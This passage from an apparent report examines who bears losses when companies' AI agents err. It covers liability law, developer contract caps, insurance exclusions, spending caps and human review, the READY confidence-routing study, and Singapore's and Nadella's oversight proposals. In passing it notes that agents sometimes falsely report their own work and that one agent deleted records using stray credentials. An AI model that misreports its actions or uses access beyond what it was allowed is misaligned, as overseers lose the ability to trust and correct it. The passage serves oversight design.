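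The Taskforce published its statement four months before their paper, but its reasoning suggests an answer to each step of their argument.

| Premise | The Taskforce's likely answer |
|---|---|
| An agent is not a legal person, so a person or company must bear the consequences of its acts | True, and the law can choose among those who develop, deploy and use it |
| Penalties and supervision do not work on software as they do on people | True of vicarious liability, but contract and negligence law apply to the people behind the software |
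| Technical records show what an agent could access, but not who is legally responsible for it | This is a problem of evidence, and opaque evidence is not unique to AI |
| Courts work too slowly for agents that act at machine speed | Courts have adapted to new technology before |
| Therefore the law needs new infrastructure, including a public register of agents | England does not need a new liability regime for AI |

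Both sides accept the first premise. The second is true but proves less than it seems to, because a penalty only has to give the retailer a reason to narrow the agent's access, even if it can't influence the model. Blycha and colleagues object that nobody can supervise each act at machine speed, but a company can set limits before the agent starts, as it does with other fast machinery.

The third premise is the strongest. If an unidentified agent enters the supplier's system from a rented cloud server, the supplier may never learn which company sent it, and no liability rule helps a supplier that doesn't know whom to sue. A register could help, but only if it included the agents most likely to cause harm.

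The fourth premise does not distinguish preventing harm from paying for it. Knight Capital's software did its damage in 45 minutes, and although the SEC issued its order more than a year later, there was no doubt about which company was responsible. Courts cannot stop an agent in the middle of a task, but they can assign liability afterward, as they do with careless drivers.

The conclusions are compatible, since a register is not a liability regime. Blycha and colleagues are also promoting an architecture they designed, which gives them a reason to emphasise the gap. Their point about foreseeability weakens their case, because if unpredictability is part of the risk a deployer should foresee, negligence law will cover many of the acts that supposedly fall into that gap.

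People who speak of a liability gap may mean that no rule applies, that the rule is uncertain, or that the rule is clear but proving a claim costs too much. The first claim is mostly wrong. When a careful company's agent causes harm that was unforeseeable, the rule in English law is that the victim bears the loss. Anyone who finds that unfair has reason to argue for strict liability or broader vicarious liability, since a register would not change who bears the loss.

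Liability is more uncertain on some questions than others. Nobody yet knows how broadly courts will define a foreseeable kind of act, or whether the developer of an agent more autonomous than Perplexity's would count as the one gaining access. Emerging Payments Association Asia, a payments industry group, says the Asia-Pacific region has no agreed standard on who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of similar uncertainty. Court decisions will settle some of these questions, as the *Mobley* case is doing for hiring software.

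The cost of proof is likely to defeat more claims than either. Suppose the supplier has a 50% chance of recovering its $80,000, but has to spend $45,000 it cannot get back on lawyers and experts. On average it would recover $40,000, which is $5,000 less than it spent, so it will probably not sue, even if the rule favours it. If the retailer had to hand over its logs and the court presumed causation, the supplier's chance might rise to 70% and its costs fall to $25,000. Suing would then be worth $31,000 on average.

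Unlike AB 316 or a register, the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have changed those numbers for claims against deployers. Hiring an expert may not be worthwhile for a small loss, even if the claimant is certain to win. Jake Moffatt could afford to pursue Air Canada for a few hundred dollars because he had the chatbot's mistake in writing. If an agent refused a customer's refund without explanation, the customer would need the retailer's records to show why.

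## How contracts and insurance divide the loss

A company that has to compensate a third party for what its agent did may be able to recover the money from the developer under their contract, or from its insurer. Often neither will pay much. The standard terms of two leading developers cap their liability at a year's fees. Ordinary business insurance never covered some of the losses that agents cause, and insurers have begun to exclude others.

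The victim's claim stands even if the developer or the insurer refuses to cover the loss. If the retailer owes a supplier $80,000, it still has to pay.

### What developers' terms leave with the deployer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap the damages that Anthropic and a business customer can owe each other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A retailer that pays $3,000 a month could recover at most $36,000 from Anthropic, even if its agent caused larger losses. The terms also rule out damages for indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data, even if Anthropic could have foreseen them.

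The cap matters only if the customer shows that Anthropic broke a promise or was negligent, and Anthropic promises very little in its terms. It provides its services "as is" and does not guarantee accurate outputs. The customer must decide where human review is appropriate and is responsible for all activity under its account. An agent that pays the wrong refund therefore does not put Anthropic in breach of contract.

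OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 has a similar cap, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same 12-month limit in the January 2026 version. The 2025 agreement is a little more generous because OpenAI promises that its services will largely match their documentation and lifts the cap for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and wilful misconduct.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also contain a section on agents, which ConductAtlas lists as a change made on September 30. Under this section, the customer decides "what access, authority, and instructions" to give an agent, must set limits and review the agent's actions, and is responsible for what the agent does and buys. The terms are a contract between OpenAI and its customer, so they don't determine whether an agent's purchase binds the customer to the seller.

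| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most the developer normally owes? | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Which lawsuits by others will it cover? | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Which lawsuits must the customer cover? | Those related to the customer's inputs, or to use that breaks certain rules | Those related to the customer's content or applications, or to use that breaks the agreement |
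| What does it owe for trial versions? | 12 months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less | Nothing |

The $1,000 limit comes from Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. It matters because developers often release new agent features as trial versions first.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal liability. The developers' indemnities protect a customer if, for example, a publisher sues over text that the model copied. They do not cover claims from a supplier whose orders an agent cancelled or an applicant it unfairly rejected. The copyright promise also has exceptions that could affect agents. OpenAI's does not apply when a customer combines the output with products that OpenAI did not provide, and most business agents combine a model's output with the company's own software.

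Customers also indemnify the developers. Suppose the retailer built its agent on an OpenAI model, and the supplier with the $80,000 loss sues OpenAI. The cap does not bind the supplier, which never agreed to it. But OpenAI can demand that the retailer cover the claim, because it relates to an application the retailer built. Indemnities are outside the cap, so the retailer could owe the full $80,000 plus legal costs. OpenAI would normally owe the retailer no more than a year's service fees for the same event.

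A retailer that buys a finished agent usually has a contract only with the product vendor. The vendor is the model developer's customer, and the developer's standard terms limit how much of the loss the vendor can pass on to the developer. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

There is a reasonable case for the cap. The developer charges $36,000 a year and cannot see whether the retailer has connected the model to a $20 refund tool or to its main bank account. The retailer knows this and can limit the agent's access. Without a cap, one faulty update could also ruin the developer. If 10,000 customers lost $400,000 each, their losses would total $4 billion, against $360 million in annual fees.

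In the same example, the cap gives the developer less reason to test the update carefully. Only the developer can test it before release, yet under the cap it would bear at most 9% of the loss. Protecting its reputation is another reason to be careful, but customers can judge that reputation only by failures that become public.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic warns investors its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what agents do. The warning appears in Anthropic's autumn 2026 prospectus, a document that describes a company's business and risks to investors before it sells shares.

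A cap on liability may be unenforceable because the law limits what a contract can exclude. For example, California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or deliberate harm. Even an enforceable cap may be inadequate, because it does not bind third parties who never agreed to it.

The prospectus also says it is unsettled whether, or when, an agent's action binds the person or organisation that deployed it, and whether the law will treat that action as a product, a service or something else. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects it could face claims from both customers and users. Anthropic may therefore be sued even though the terms make customers responsible for their accounts.

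The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus show that its lawyers consider the question of liability open. They are not forecasts, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from investors who might later complain that they weren't warned. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has given only a rough indication of how the regulator might answer the question. In September he suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct agents, but then asked whether an innocent user should pay for a result nobody foresaw.

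### Which policy covers which claim

Companies buy separate insurance policies for different kinds of claim. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* explains that coverage usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, whatever technology was involved. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Policy | What it usually covers | A claim involving an agent |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation | The agent tells a customer that a faulty heater is safe, and it starts a fire |
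| Professional liability, or errors and omissions | Clients' losses from mistakes in a service or technology | A software firm's agent deletes a client's bookings |
| Cyber | Data breaches, break-ins and some kinds of fraud | The agent emails customer records to a stranger |
| Employment practices | Claims by staff and applicants, including for discrimination | Older applicants sue over a screening agent |
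| Directors and officers | Claims over how directors ran the company or what they told investors | Shareholders sue a board that never monitored its agents |

Until recently, most of these policies did not mention AI. A policy that covers discrimination claims and doesn't exclude AI will probably still cover a claim over a biased agent, which insurers call "silent" cover.

One incident can fall under several insurance policies or none. If a retailer's agent uses a stray password to cancel a supplier's orders, the supplier might sue for negligence, for damage to its data or for unauthorised access. Fenwick calls this "classification risk", because whether the insurer pays can depend on how the lawsuit is worded. The retailer doesn't choose that wording and may not have the policy that fits. For example, a retailer that sells no professional services may never have bought professional liability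 cover.

### The exclusions of January 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes what each one removes:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation and invasion of privacy.
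- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 applies to a separate policy for harm caused by a company's products or finished work, and removes cover for injury and property damage.

The clauses define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", such as text or code. Any agent built on a language model fits that definition.

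The exclusion clauses matter less to the retailer than their publicity suggests, because general liability insurance has generally not covered purely financial loss. Even without them, a policy would not pay for double refunds, surplus heaters or a supplier's lost sales. The clauses would matter if the agent's bad advice led to the heater fire and $300,000 of damage to a customer's house. An ordinary policy would normally cover that claim, but one with CG 40 47 would not.

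The clauses apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and the law firm Lathrop GPM warns that even incidental use of an AI tool may be enough. Suppose an employee gives the bad advice after reading the agent's summary of the safety manual. The insurer could argue that the fire arose out of the summary, and the retailer could answer that the employee caused it. No leading case yet shows how courts will read the clauses.

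It is unclear how many policies contain AI exclusions. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show that it has done so. According to a Claims Journal article republished by Carrier Management, Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusion clauses, did not yet know how many insurers were adopting them. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover and so stands to gain from the exclusions, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately.

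### Broader exclusions

Some insurers have gone much further in other kinds of policy. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for directors', professional and fiduciary policies, removes cover for any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Because that wording isn't limited to the policyholder's own agents, it could also exclude claims involving a supplier's agent or a fraudster's AI-written email.

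The absolute exclusions that Lathrop GPM has seen also appear in employment policies. They can bar coverage for claims over statements by chatbots and virtual agents, inadequate supervision of AI, and any product or service that contains AI. They are not limited to generative AI, so an older program that only scores CVs could trigger them.

Absolute exclusions probably matter more to most deployers than the ISO clauses, because they remove cover that companies actually had. An employer with an ordinary employment policy could expect its insurer to pay for lawyers to defend a discrimination claim. With an absolute exclusion, it could lose that cover because an agent read the job applications first. The exclusion could also remove directors' cover for claims that they failed to monitor the company's agents.

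Cyber insurance has changed less. Fenwick calls it the most stable source of cover for AI risks, and some insurers have confirmed they will cover fraud using deepfakes. But PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reports that insurers are moving to cap cover for AI losses in cyber policies too. Cyber insurance also offers little protection to a company whose agent makes an expensive mistake without a break-in or leak.

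### Dedicated AI policies

A company can now buy insurance written specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re and smaller firms such as Armilla, Corgi and Embroker sell it, with limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums ranging from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS.

Before its launch, Testudo planned a policy that would cover a third party's financial loss from negligent errors in AI outputs, which general liability insurance mostly leaves out. It would also cover injury, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement and accidental disclosure of data. The policy would be "claims-made", paying only for claims made while it is in force. A retailer that cancels such a policy in December normally has no cover if an applicant sues in March over a rejection the previous summer.

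Testudo intended the policy for companies that use a vendor's AI. It would not insure developers or firms that customise a model for a particular application. A retailer that writes some instructions for a vendor's agent would probably qualify, but one that builds its own agent on a rented model might not. The plan did not include lengthy audits, so the policy is easier to buy, but the insurer may not know whether the refund tool has a limit.

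Large companies can also use a captive, an insurance company that they own. A captive can cover losses that commercial policies exclude, but it pays with the corporate group's own money. It spreads a loss over several years without passing it to anyone else.

### The argument that agents are uninsurable

A risk is uninsurable if no insurer can charge a price that covers the likely claims and that customers will still pay. The exclusions might suggest that insurers have reached that conclusion about AI. Fenwick lists the reasons they give, including opaque systems, losses that are hard to model and the potential for harm on a large scale. The argument can be set out in five steps:

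1. An insurer needs data on past losses to set a price.
2. It needs losses that mostly happen at different times, so that many customers' premiums can pay for a few customers' claims.
3. It needs a clear definition of what it covers.
4. Agents provide none of these.
5. Therefore insurers are withdrawing because the risk is uninsurable.

Data is scarce. Public lists of incidents don't give a failure rate, and lawsuits don't provide one either. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits rose 137% between 2024 and 2025, but its largest categories included patent, copyright and privacy claims, which are little help in assessing agents that pay refunds.

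Insurers with little data on a risk can still cover it, but they charge more. Suppose an insurer knows only that a company's yearly chance of a $2 million loss is between one in 1,000 and one in 50. The expected yearly loss is between $2,000 and $40,000. A $40,000 premium covers the expected loss even at the top of that range, but companies with careful controls will find it too high, and those that do buy may be the riskiest. The insurer can reduce this problem by offering lower coverage limits, asking about controls and adjusting the price each year as claims come in.

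Shared faults are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $400,000. It expects ten claims a year, or $4 million. If the losses are independent, it will receive between four and 16 claims in about 19 years out of 20, so it will rarely need more than $6.4 million. But if all the retailers use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault in that model that affects them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing each year and a 1% chance of paying $400 million. Premiums of $4 million a year would take a century to raise that sum.

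An insurer can limit this danger by covering fewer customers of any one model and paying less to each. With 200 customers per model and a limit of $50,000 each, a single fault would cost it at most $10 million. The retailer would bear the other $350,000 of its loss. Limits like these may not be enough for the worst cases. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That is a good reason to doubt that such a catastrophe is insurable, but it has little bearing on an ordinary refund error.

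The third step is the weakest because insurers write the definitions. It may be unclear exactly what counts as "generative AI", but an insurer could cover something much narrower, such as wrong payments by a named agent up to $100,000.

The last step does not follow even if the first four are true, because the exclusions have another explanation. Insurers priced their older policies without considering agents, so an exclusion lets them stop covering a risthat nobody paid for and sell cover for it separately. Lam argues that insurers without exclusions might "just walk away from the risk" and refuse to insure the customer. He has an interest in defending his own clauses, but the argument makes sense for a business whose use of AI is a small part of its risk. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, expects that some insurers may cover AI for an extra premium instead of excluding it.

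Cyber insurance developed in much the same way. About a decade ago, companies that had suffered attacks successfully argued that their traditional policies covered the losses because those policies didn't exclude them. Insurers then added exclusions and created separate cyber policies, for which there is now an established market. Cyber policies still commonly exclude war and failures of infrastructure such as the power grid, which could hit many customers at once.

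If AI insurance follows the same course as cyber insurance, companies will be able to insure ordinary errors but not a failure that affects everyone using a popular model. Cyber insurance is an imperfect precedent because it began with recognisable events such as break-ins, whereas an agent's error can look like any other bad business decision, which few insurers cover. Fenwick also finds AI cover more fragmented than cyber cover was.

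Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability for deployers would hinder the use of agents if companies could not insure or otherwise manage the exposure.

### One bad refund run

Suppose the vendor of the retailer's agent releases a faulty update that makes the agent pay every refund twice for a month. The extra payments total $400,000. The retailer writes to the customers and recovers half the money, spending $15,000 on staff time. Its loss is $215,000.

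The retailer turns first to the vendor, whose terms resemble those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If the vendor promised only a service "as is", the retailer may be unable to show a breach. If the vendor did break a promise, it may argue that the overpayments are an indirect loss that the contract excludes. Even if the retailer wins on both points, it recovers no more than one year's fees ($36,000), less the cost of the dispute, so it still bears at least $179,000, or 83% of the loss.

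The retailer's insurance probably won't cover the loss. Nobody has suffered injury or property damage, so general liability insurance does not apply, with or without the January exclusions. There was no break-in or leak for a cyber policy to cover. A dedicated policy like Testudo's would pay for third parties' losses, but here the third parties gained money at the retailer's expense.

The result could change if a fraudster's emails had tricked the agent into paying twice. Some cyber policies cover fraud by deception, but the wording may require that an employee was deceived, so the insurer might dispute whether deceiving software counts. The retailer would also need its agent's logs to prove the manipulation.

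Now suppose the update had instead made the agent wrongly refuse 5,000 refunds worth $200,000. The customers sue, and the retailer spends $60,000 on lawyers and on compensation beyond the refunds. This time third parties have lost money, so a dedicated policy might pay the $60,000, minus any share of each claim the retailer agreed to bear. It would probably not pay the $200,000, because the retailer owed its customers that money anyway.

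## Permission limits and human review

A retailer will usually bear most of the losses its agent causes, so preventing losses matters more than recovering them. Companies already apply most of the available preventive measures to employees and ordinary software.

| Measure | The retailer's version | Exposure it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The agent's login can pay refunds but cannot delete records | Operational |
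| Spending caps | The payment system rejects any agent refund above $200 and stops at $16,000 a day | Financial |
| Separate test and live systems | New instructions run on a copy of the shop first | Operational |
| Delayed or reversible actions | Refunds wait 24 hours before the money leaves | Operational and financial |
| Approval of large items | The purchasing manager approves stock orders above $50,000 | Financial and legal |
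| Records | A log shows every tool call, amount and approval | Legal |
| A named responsible person | One manager sets the limits and can stop the agent | All three |

A company can limit a credential to certain systems, operations and amounts, and set it to expire. Limiting the agent's own login is not enough if staff leave broader credentials in files the agent can read, as happened at PocketOS. The main drawback of tight limits is that an agent with too little access stops halfway through a job. The quickest fix is to give it more access, so permissions tend to grow unless someone regularly removes the ones it no longer needs.

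A separate test system protects the live one only if the agent being tested has no login for the live system. Testing also can't reveal every problem. A copy of the retailer's database can show that a new instruction deletes records, but not how a supplier's website will respond to a strange order.

Delaying some irreversible actions gives a business time to cancel them. If a retailer holds refunds for 24 hours, it can compare the day's refunds with the returned goods it received and cancel any duplicates before the money leaves. Customers wait a day longer, and the delay only helps if someone checks the refunds before they go out.

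Records of an agent's actions help staff find errors and give the company evidence in a dispute, though they don't prevent the first error. They should come from the payment system and other software that the agent cannot edit, because agents sometimes give false reports of their own work. Naming a manager makes it clear whose job it is to read the records. At Knight Capital, staff generally did not read the system's warning emails. The manager also needs the power to change the agent's access, or they will be held responsible for errors they cannot stop.

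### When a check pays for itself

Human review costs money each time, so a company has to choose which actions to check. A check is worth its cost if:

probability of an error × share of errors the reviewer catches × loss per error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes five minutes of a clerk's time and costs $3, and the retailer's agent makes an error in 0.5% of refunds. If the clerk catches every error, checking saves money only when an error would cost more than $600 (3 ÷ 0.005). If the clerk catches 80% of errors, the threshold rises to $750.

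The average refund is $40. Checking all 10,000 refunds a month would cost $30,000 and prevent $1,600 of the $2,000 in expected losses. It would also take about 830 hours, roughly the work of five full-time clerks, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

The same formula casts doubt on the retailer's rule that an employee must handle refunds above $200. A check at that amount saves an average of 80 cents. The rule makes financial sense only if at least 1.9% of large claims go wrong, nearly four times the average rate. That is plausible, since people who cheat gain more from a large refund, but the retailer should measure the rate in its own cases.

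For stock orders, by contrast, a reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes saves an average of $43 per order, given a one in 1,000 chance of a $54,000 mistake. The retailer should therefore check all 20 of its monthly orders, not only those above $50,000, even if each check takes $40 of a manager's time.

Leaving small refunds unchecked is reasonable as long as the error rate stays at 0.5%. But a review threshold based on payment size cannot detect a rise in that rate. If a faulty update makes the agent pay every refund twice, or customers share a trick for getting undeserved refunds, each payment is still about $40 and no reviewer sees it.

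A daily cap on total refunds can limit that loss. The retailer normally pays about $13,300 a day in refunds. If the payment system stops at $16,000, a fault that doubles every refund will reach the cap during the first day, after $8,000 in duplicates. Without a cap or an alarm, the same fault would cost $400,000 in a month.

Smaller faults can stay below the cap. A fault that adds 10% to the day's refunds brings the total to only about $14,700, but would cost $40,000 a month. A lower cap would catch more of these faults but would also block genuine refunds on busy days, such as after Christmas. The retailer can add a limit for each customer, which stops one person from repeating a trick but doesn't help when many people each try it once.

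Random checks help catch the errors that remain. A clerk who catches 80% of errors and checks 300 random refunds a month, at a cost of $900, has a 91% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of refunds. Staff can then search the records for similar cases.

### READY

A company can also choose what to check by how likely the agent is to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' stated confidence could guide that choice. The study, led by the AI data company Scale AI, measures how much human review an agent needs to reach a required level of reliability.

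It covers one kind of work, auditing hospital records. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes, no, or that the record is insufficient or medically ambiguous, and it states its confidence as a percentage. If the confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

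share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of review

The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. A system qualified at the 76% target only if the lower end of its margin of error, not just its average result, reached 76%.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases needing review | Estimated reliability with review | Lowest reviewer success rate that would qualify |
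|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Did not qualify |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without human review, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more of it. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. The figures imply that about 84% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. At $3 a check, a company with 10,000 cases a month would pay about $2,900 more a month for review with GPT-5.4.

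Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers used only five different confidence levels, and as a result no threshold met the researchers' requirements except one that sent everything to review. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% with very little review, but the lower end of its margin of error was 72.5%.

Comparing models at a single reliability target can mislead. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax in 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was stricter than the target required. A stricter threshold does not explain the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, since Sonnet 5 achieved higher reliability with less review.

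The larger weakness is that no clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right answer 90% of the time. If the true figure were 80%, Sonnet 5 would still qualify, but GPT-5.4 would narrowly fail. The assumption also makes any target above 90% unreachable. Even at a target of 85%, every system needed review in more than 90% of cases.

Few companies would accept 76% reliability for refunds. The method could still help the retailer, but its refunds are so small that the agent's confidence would have to predict errors very well. Checking $40 refunds is worth the cost only if the agent can identify a group in which more than 9% are wrong, about 19 times the average rate.

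### Whether reviewers catch errors

Real reviewers may catch far fewer than 80% of errors, partly because errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reading a refund file is a different task, but a clerk who finds nothing wrong in 199 files out of 200 has a similar reason to stop looking carefully.

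Some people stop approving individual actions altogether, as experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent often do, but this is at least visible in the records. A clerk who clicks "approve" without reading leaves the same record as one who checked every detail, unless the company also records how long each approval took.

Reviewers also tend to defer to automated advice, which is known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. If the retailer's clerks caught only 20% of the agent's errors, a $3 check would save more than it cost only for amounts above $3,000.

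Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Review can still help, because the pair can outperform the agent alone even when it does worse than the person alone. But a company should not assume that two checks are better than one. They also cite research showing that compulsory review can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

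Reviewers can introduce errors as well as miss them. Suppose a clerk checks all 10,000 refunds and catches 40 of the agent's 50 errors, but wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions. That creates about 100 new errors, leaving the retailer with about 110 instead of 50. The review reduces the number of errors only if the clerk overturns fewer than about 0.4% of the correct decisions.

The retailer can test its reviewers by planting refunds it knows are wrong and blocking them before payment. If a clerk catches 16 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may help clerks stay attentive. Showing clerks the order and the customer's message before the agent's recommendation may make them less likely to defer to the agent, since they have to form their own view first.

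### What official guidance expects

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Conventus Law describes it as the world's first governance framework designed specifically for such systems. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for their agents.

According to a government summary, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, companies should choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data before deployment. They should also decide when a person must approve an action, test the agent, restrict it to approved services and train its users.

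Because of automation bias, companies should combine approval points with regular audits and real-time monitoring, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. They should also divide responsibility clearly among managers, product teams and security teams, and set outside suppliers' obligations by contract. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May 20 update to the framework added case studies and further advice on automation bias and third-party agents.

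Financial firms face more formal expectations. On October 7, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. They apply to all financial institutions, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* notes that they cover AI agents. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that boards and senior managers must oversee AI risk, with clearly assigned responsibilities. Firms have until October 2027 to meet the first part and until October 2028 to meet the rest. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

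Under the MAS guidelines, a bank is accountable for AI in the services it delivers even if another company developed or runs the system, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The retailer's bank would therefore have to answer to MAS for a vendor's agent, regardless of the liability terms in the vendor's contract.

MAS is also working on how agents should handle payments. A white paper it published in July with banks and financial technology companies proposes that agents make routine payments within mandates set in advance, much like the retailer's spending caps (Rahmat Lim, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026).

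In November, MAS announced that it would help develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would let a bank identify whose agent it is dealing with and what the agent may do. Some customers currently share their own logins with agents. Chia Der Jiun, who heads MAS, advised against this because there is too little assurance of safety (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). A login gives the agent all of the customer's permissions and does not show the bank what the agent is authorized to do. With the protocol, a bank could refuse a $5,000 transfer requested by an agent authorized to pay only household bills.

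Ravi Menon, a former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), asked why an agent should have looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager, as Tan (2026) reports in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*. An agent may warrant tighter limits, since it can repeat a mistake much faster than a manager can.

### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar comparison in October 2026. He argued that companies should treat advanced AI models as insider risks, the term security teams use for employees and contractors whose access could let them do harm. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, summarises the case, which runs roughly as follows:

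1. Engineers can trace what traditional software does to particular code, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour in the same way.
2. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions.
3. Any capable actor with that much access can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, even without bad intentions.
4. Companies already manage such people by confirming their identity, limiting their privileges, recording their activity and containing the damage they can do.
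5. Therefore companies should manage models the same way, with controls that sit outside the model.

Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He thinks a company that uses a model remains responsible, whatever assurances the supplier gives. He also wants companies to keep records that nobody can alter, test their systems continuously and promptly notify people affected by a failure.

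The third premise is well supported, and the conclusion follows for access limits, which work whatever the cause of an error. The comparison with employees is weaker in other respects. Fear of dismissal or prosecution, which deters most employees from abusing their access, does not deter software. Copies of one model also tend to share faults, so a company that gives each copy an employee's limits still needs a cap on their combined actions.

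Nadella (2026) addresses part of this problem in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* by recommending that no model should check its own work or be the only one a company relies on for an important result. He also warns that using models to watch one another can produce "nested black boxes", which is a good reason to back up any AI checker with a simple rule, such as the $16,000 daily cap. Microsoft sells security and identity software, so it would profit if companies followed his advice, but the advice closely matches what Singapore's framework recommends.

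His best-known proposal is an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop a model in the middle of a task. Its value depends on how quickly the harm happens. Stopping Knight Capital's software after five minutes instead of 45 would have prevented most of the loss. The deletion at PocketOS took only seconds, too little time for anyone to use the brake, so a delay on deletions would have been more useful.

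## How widely agents are used and the barriers firms report

Estimates of the share of companies using AI range from under 20% to almost 90%, and most official statistics do not count agents separately. Surveys also disagree about what holds companies back. In some, most firms without AI say they have no use for it, while in others firms want agents but worry about security.

### Why adoption figures disagree

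Philip Bunn of the Bank of England says surveys differ because of the question, its timing, the firms that receive it and the person who answers.

The wording of a survey question can nearly double the reported rate of AI use. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a nationally representative sample of employers whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In November 2025 it changed the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used "in any of its business functions". Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group found that 10% of firms reported using AI in September, under the old wording, and 17.3% in November, under the new wording. Real growth explains little of that jump. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the share rose by only 3.9 percentage points in the whole year to September. A retailer whose agent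 pays refunds might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Weighting firms by employment changes the estimate almost as much. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed answers to extra questions about AI that the Census Bureau asked that winter. They found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is roughly the share of employees whose employer uses AI.

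In the same months, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). On average, 69% said their firm used AI, and in the United States 78% did. Yotzov and colleagues describe the result as a share of firms, but Allen describes the American figure as weighted by employment. If Allen is right, the Census Bureau's 32% is the fair comparison for the 78%.

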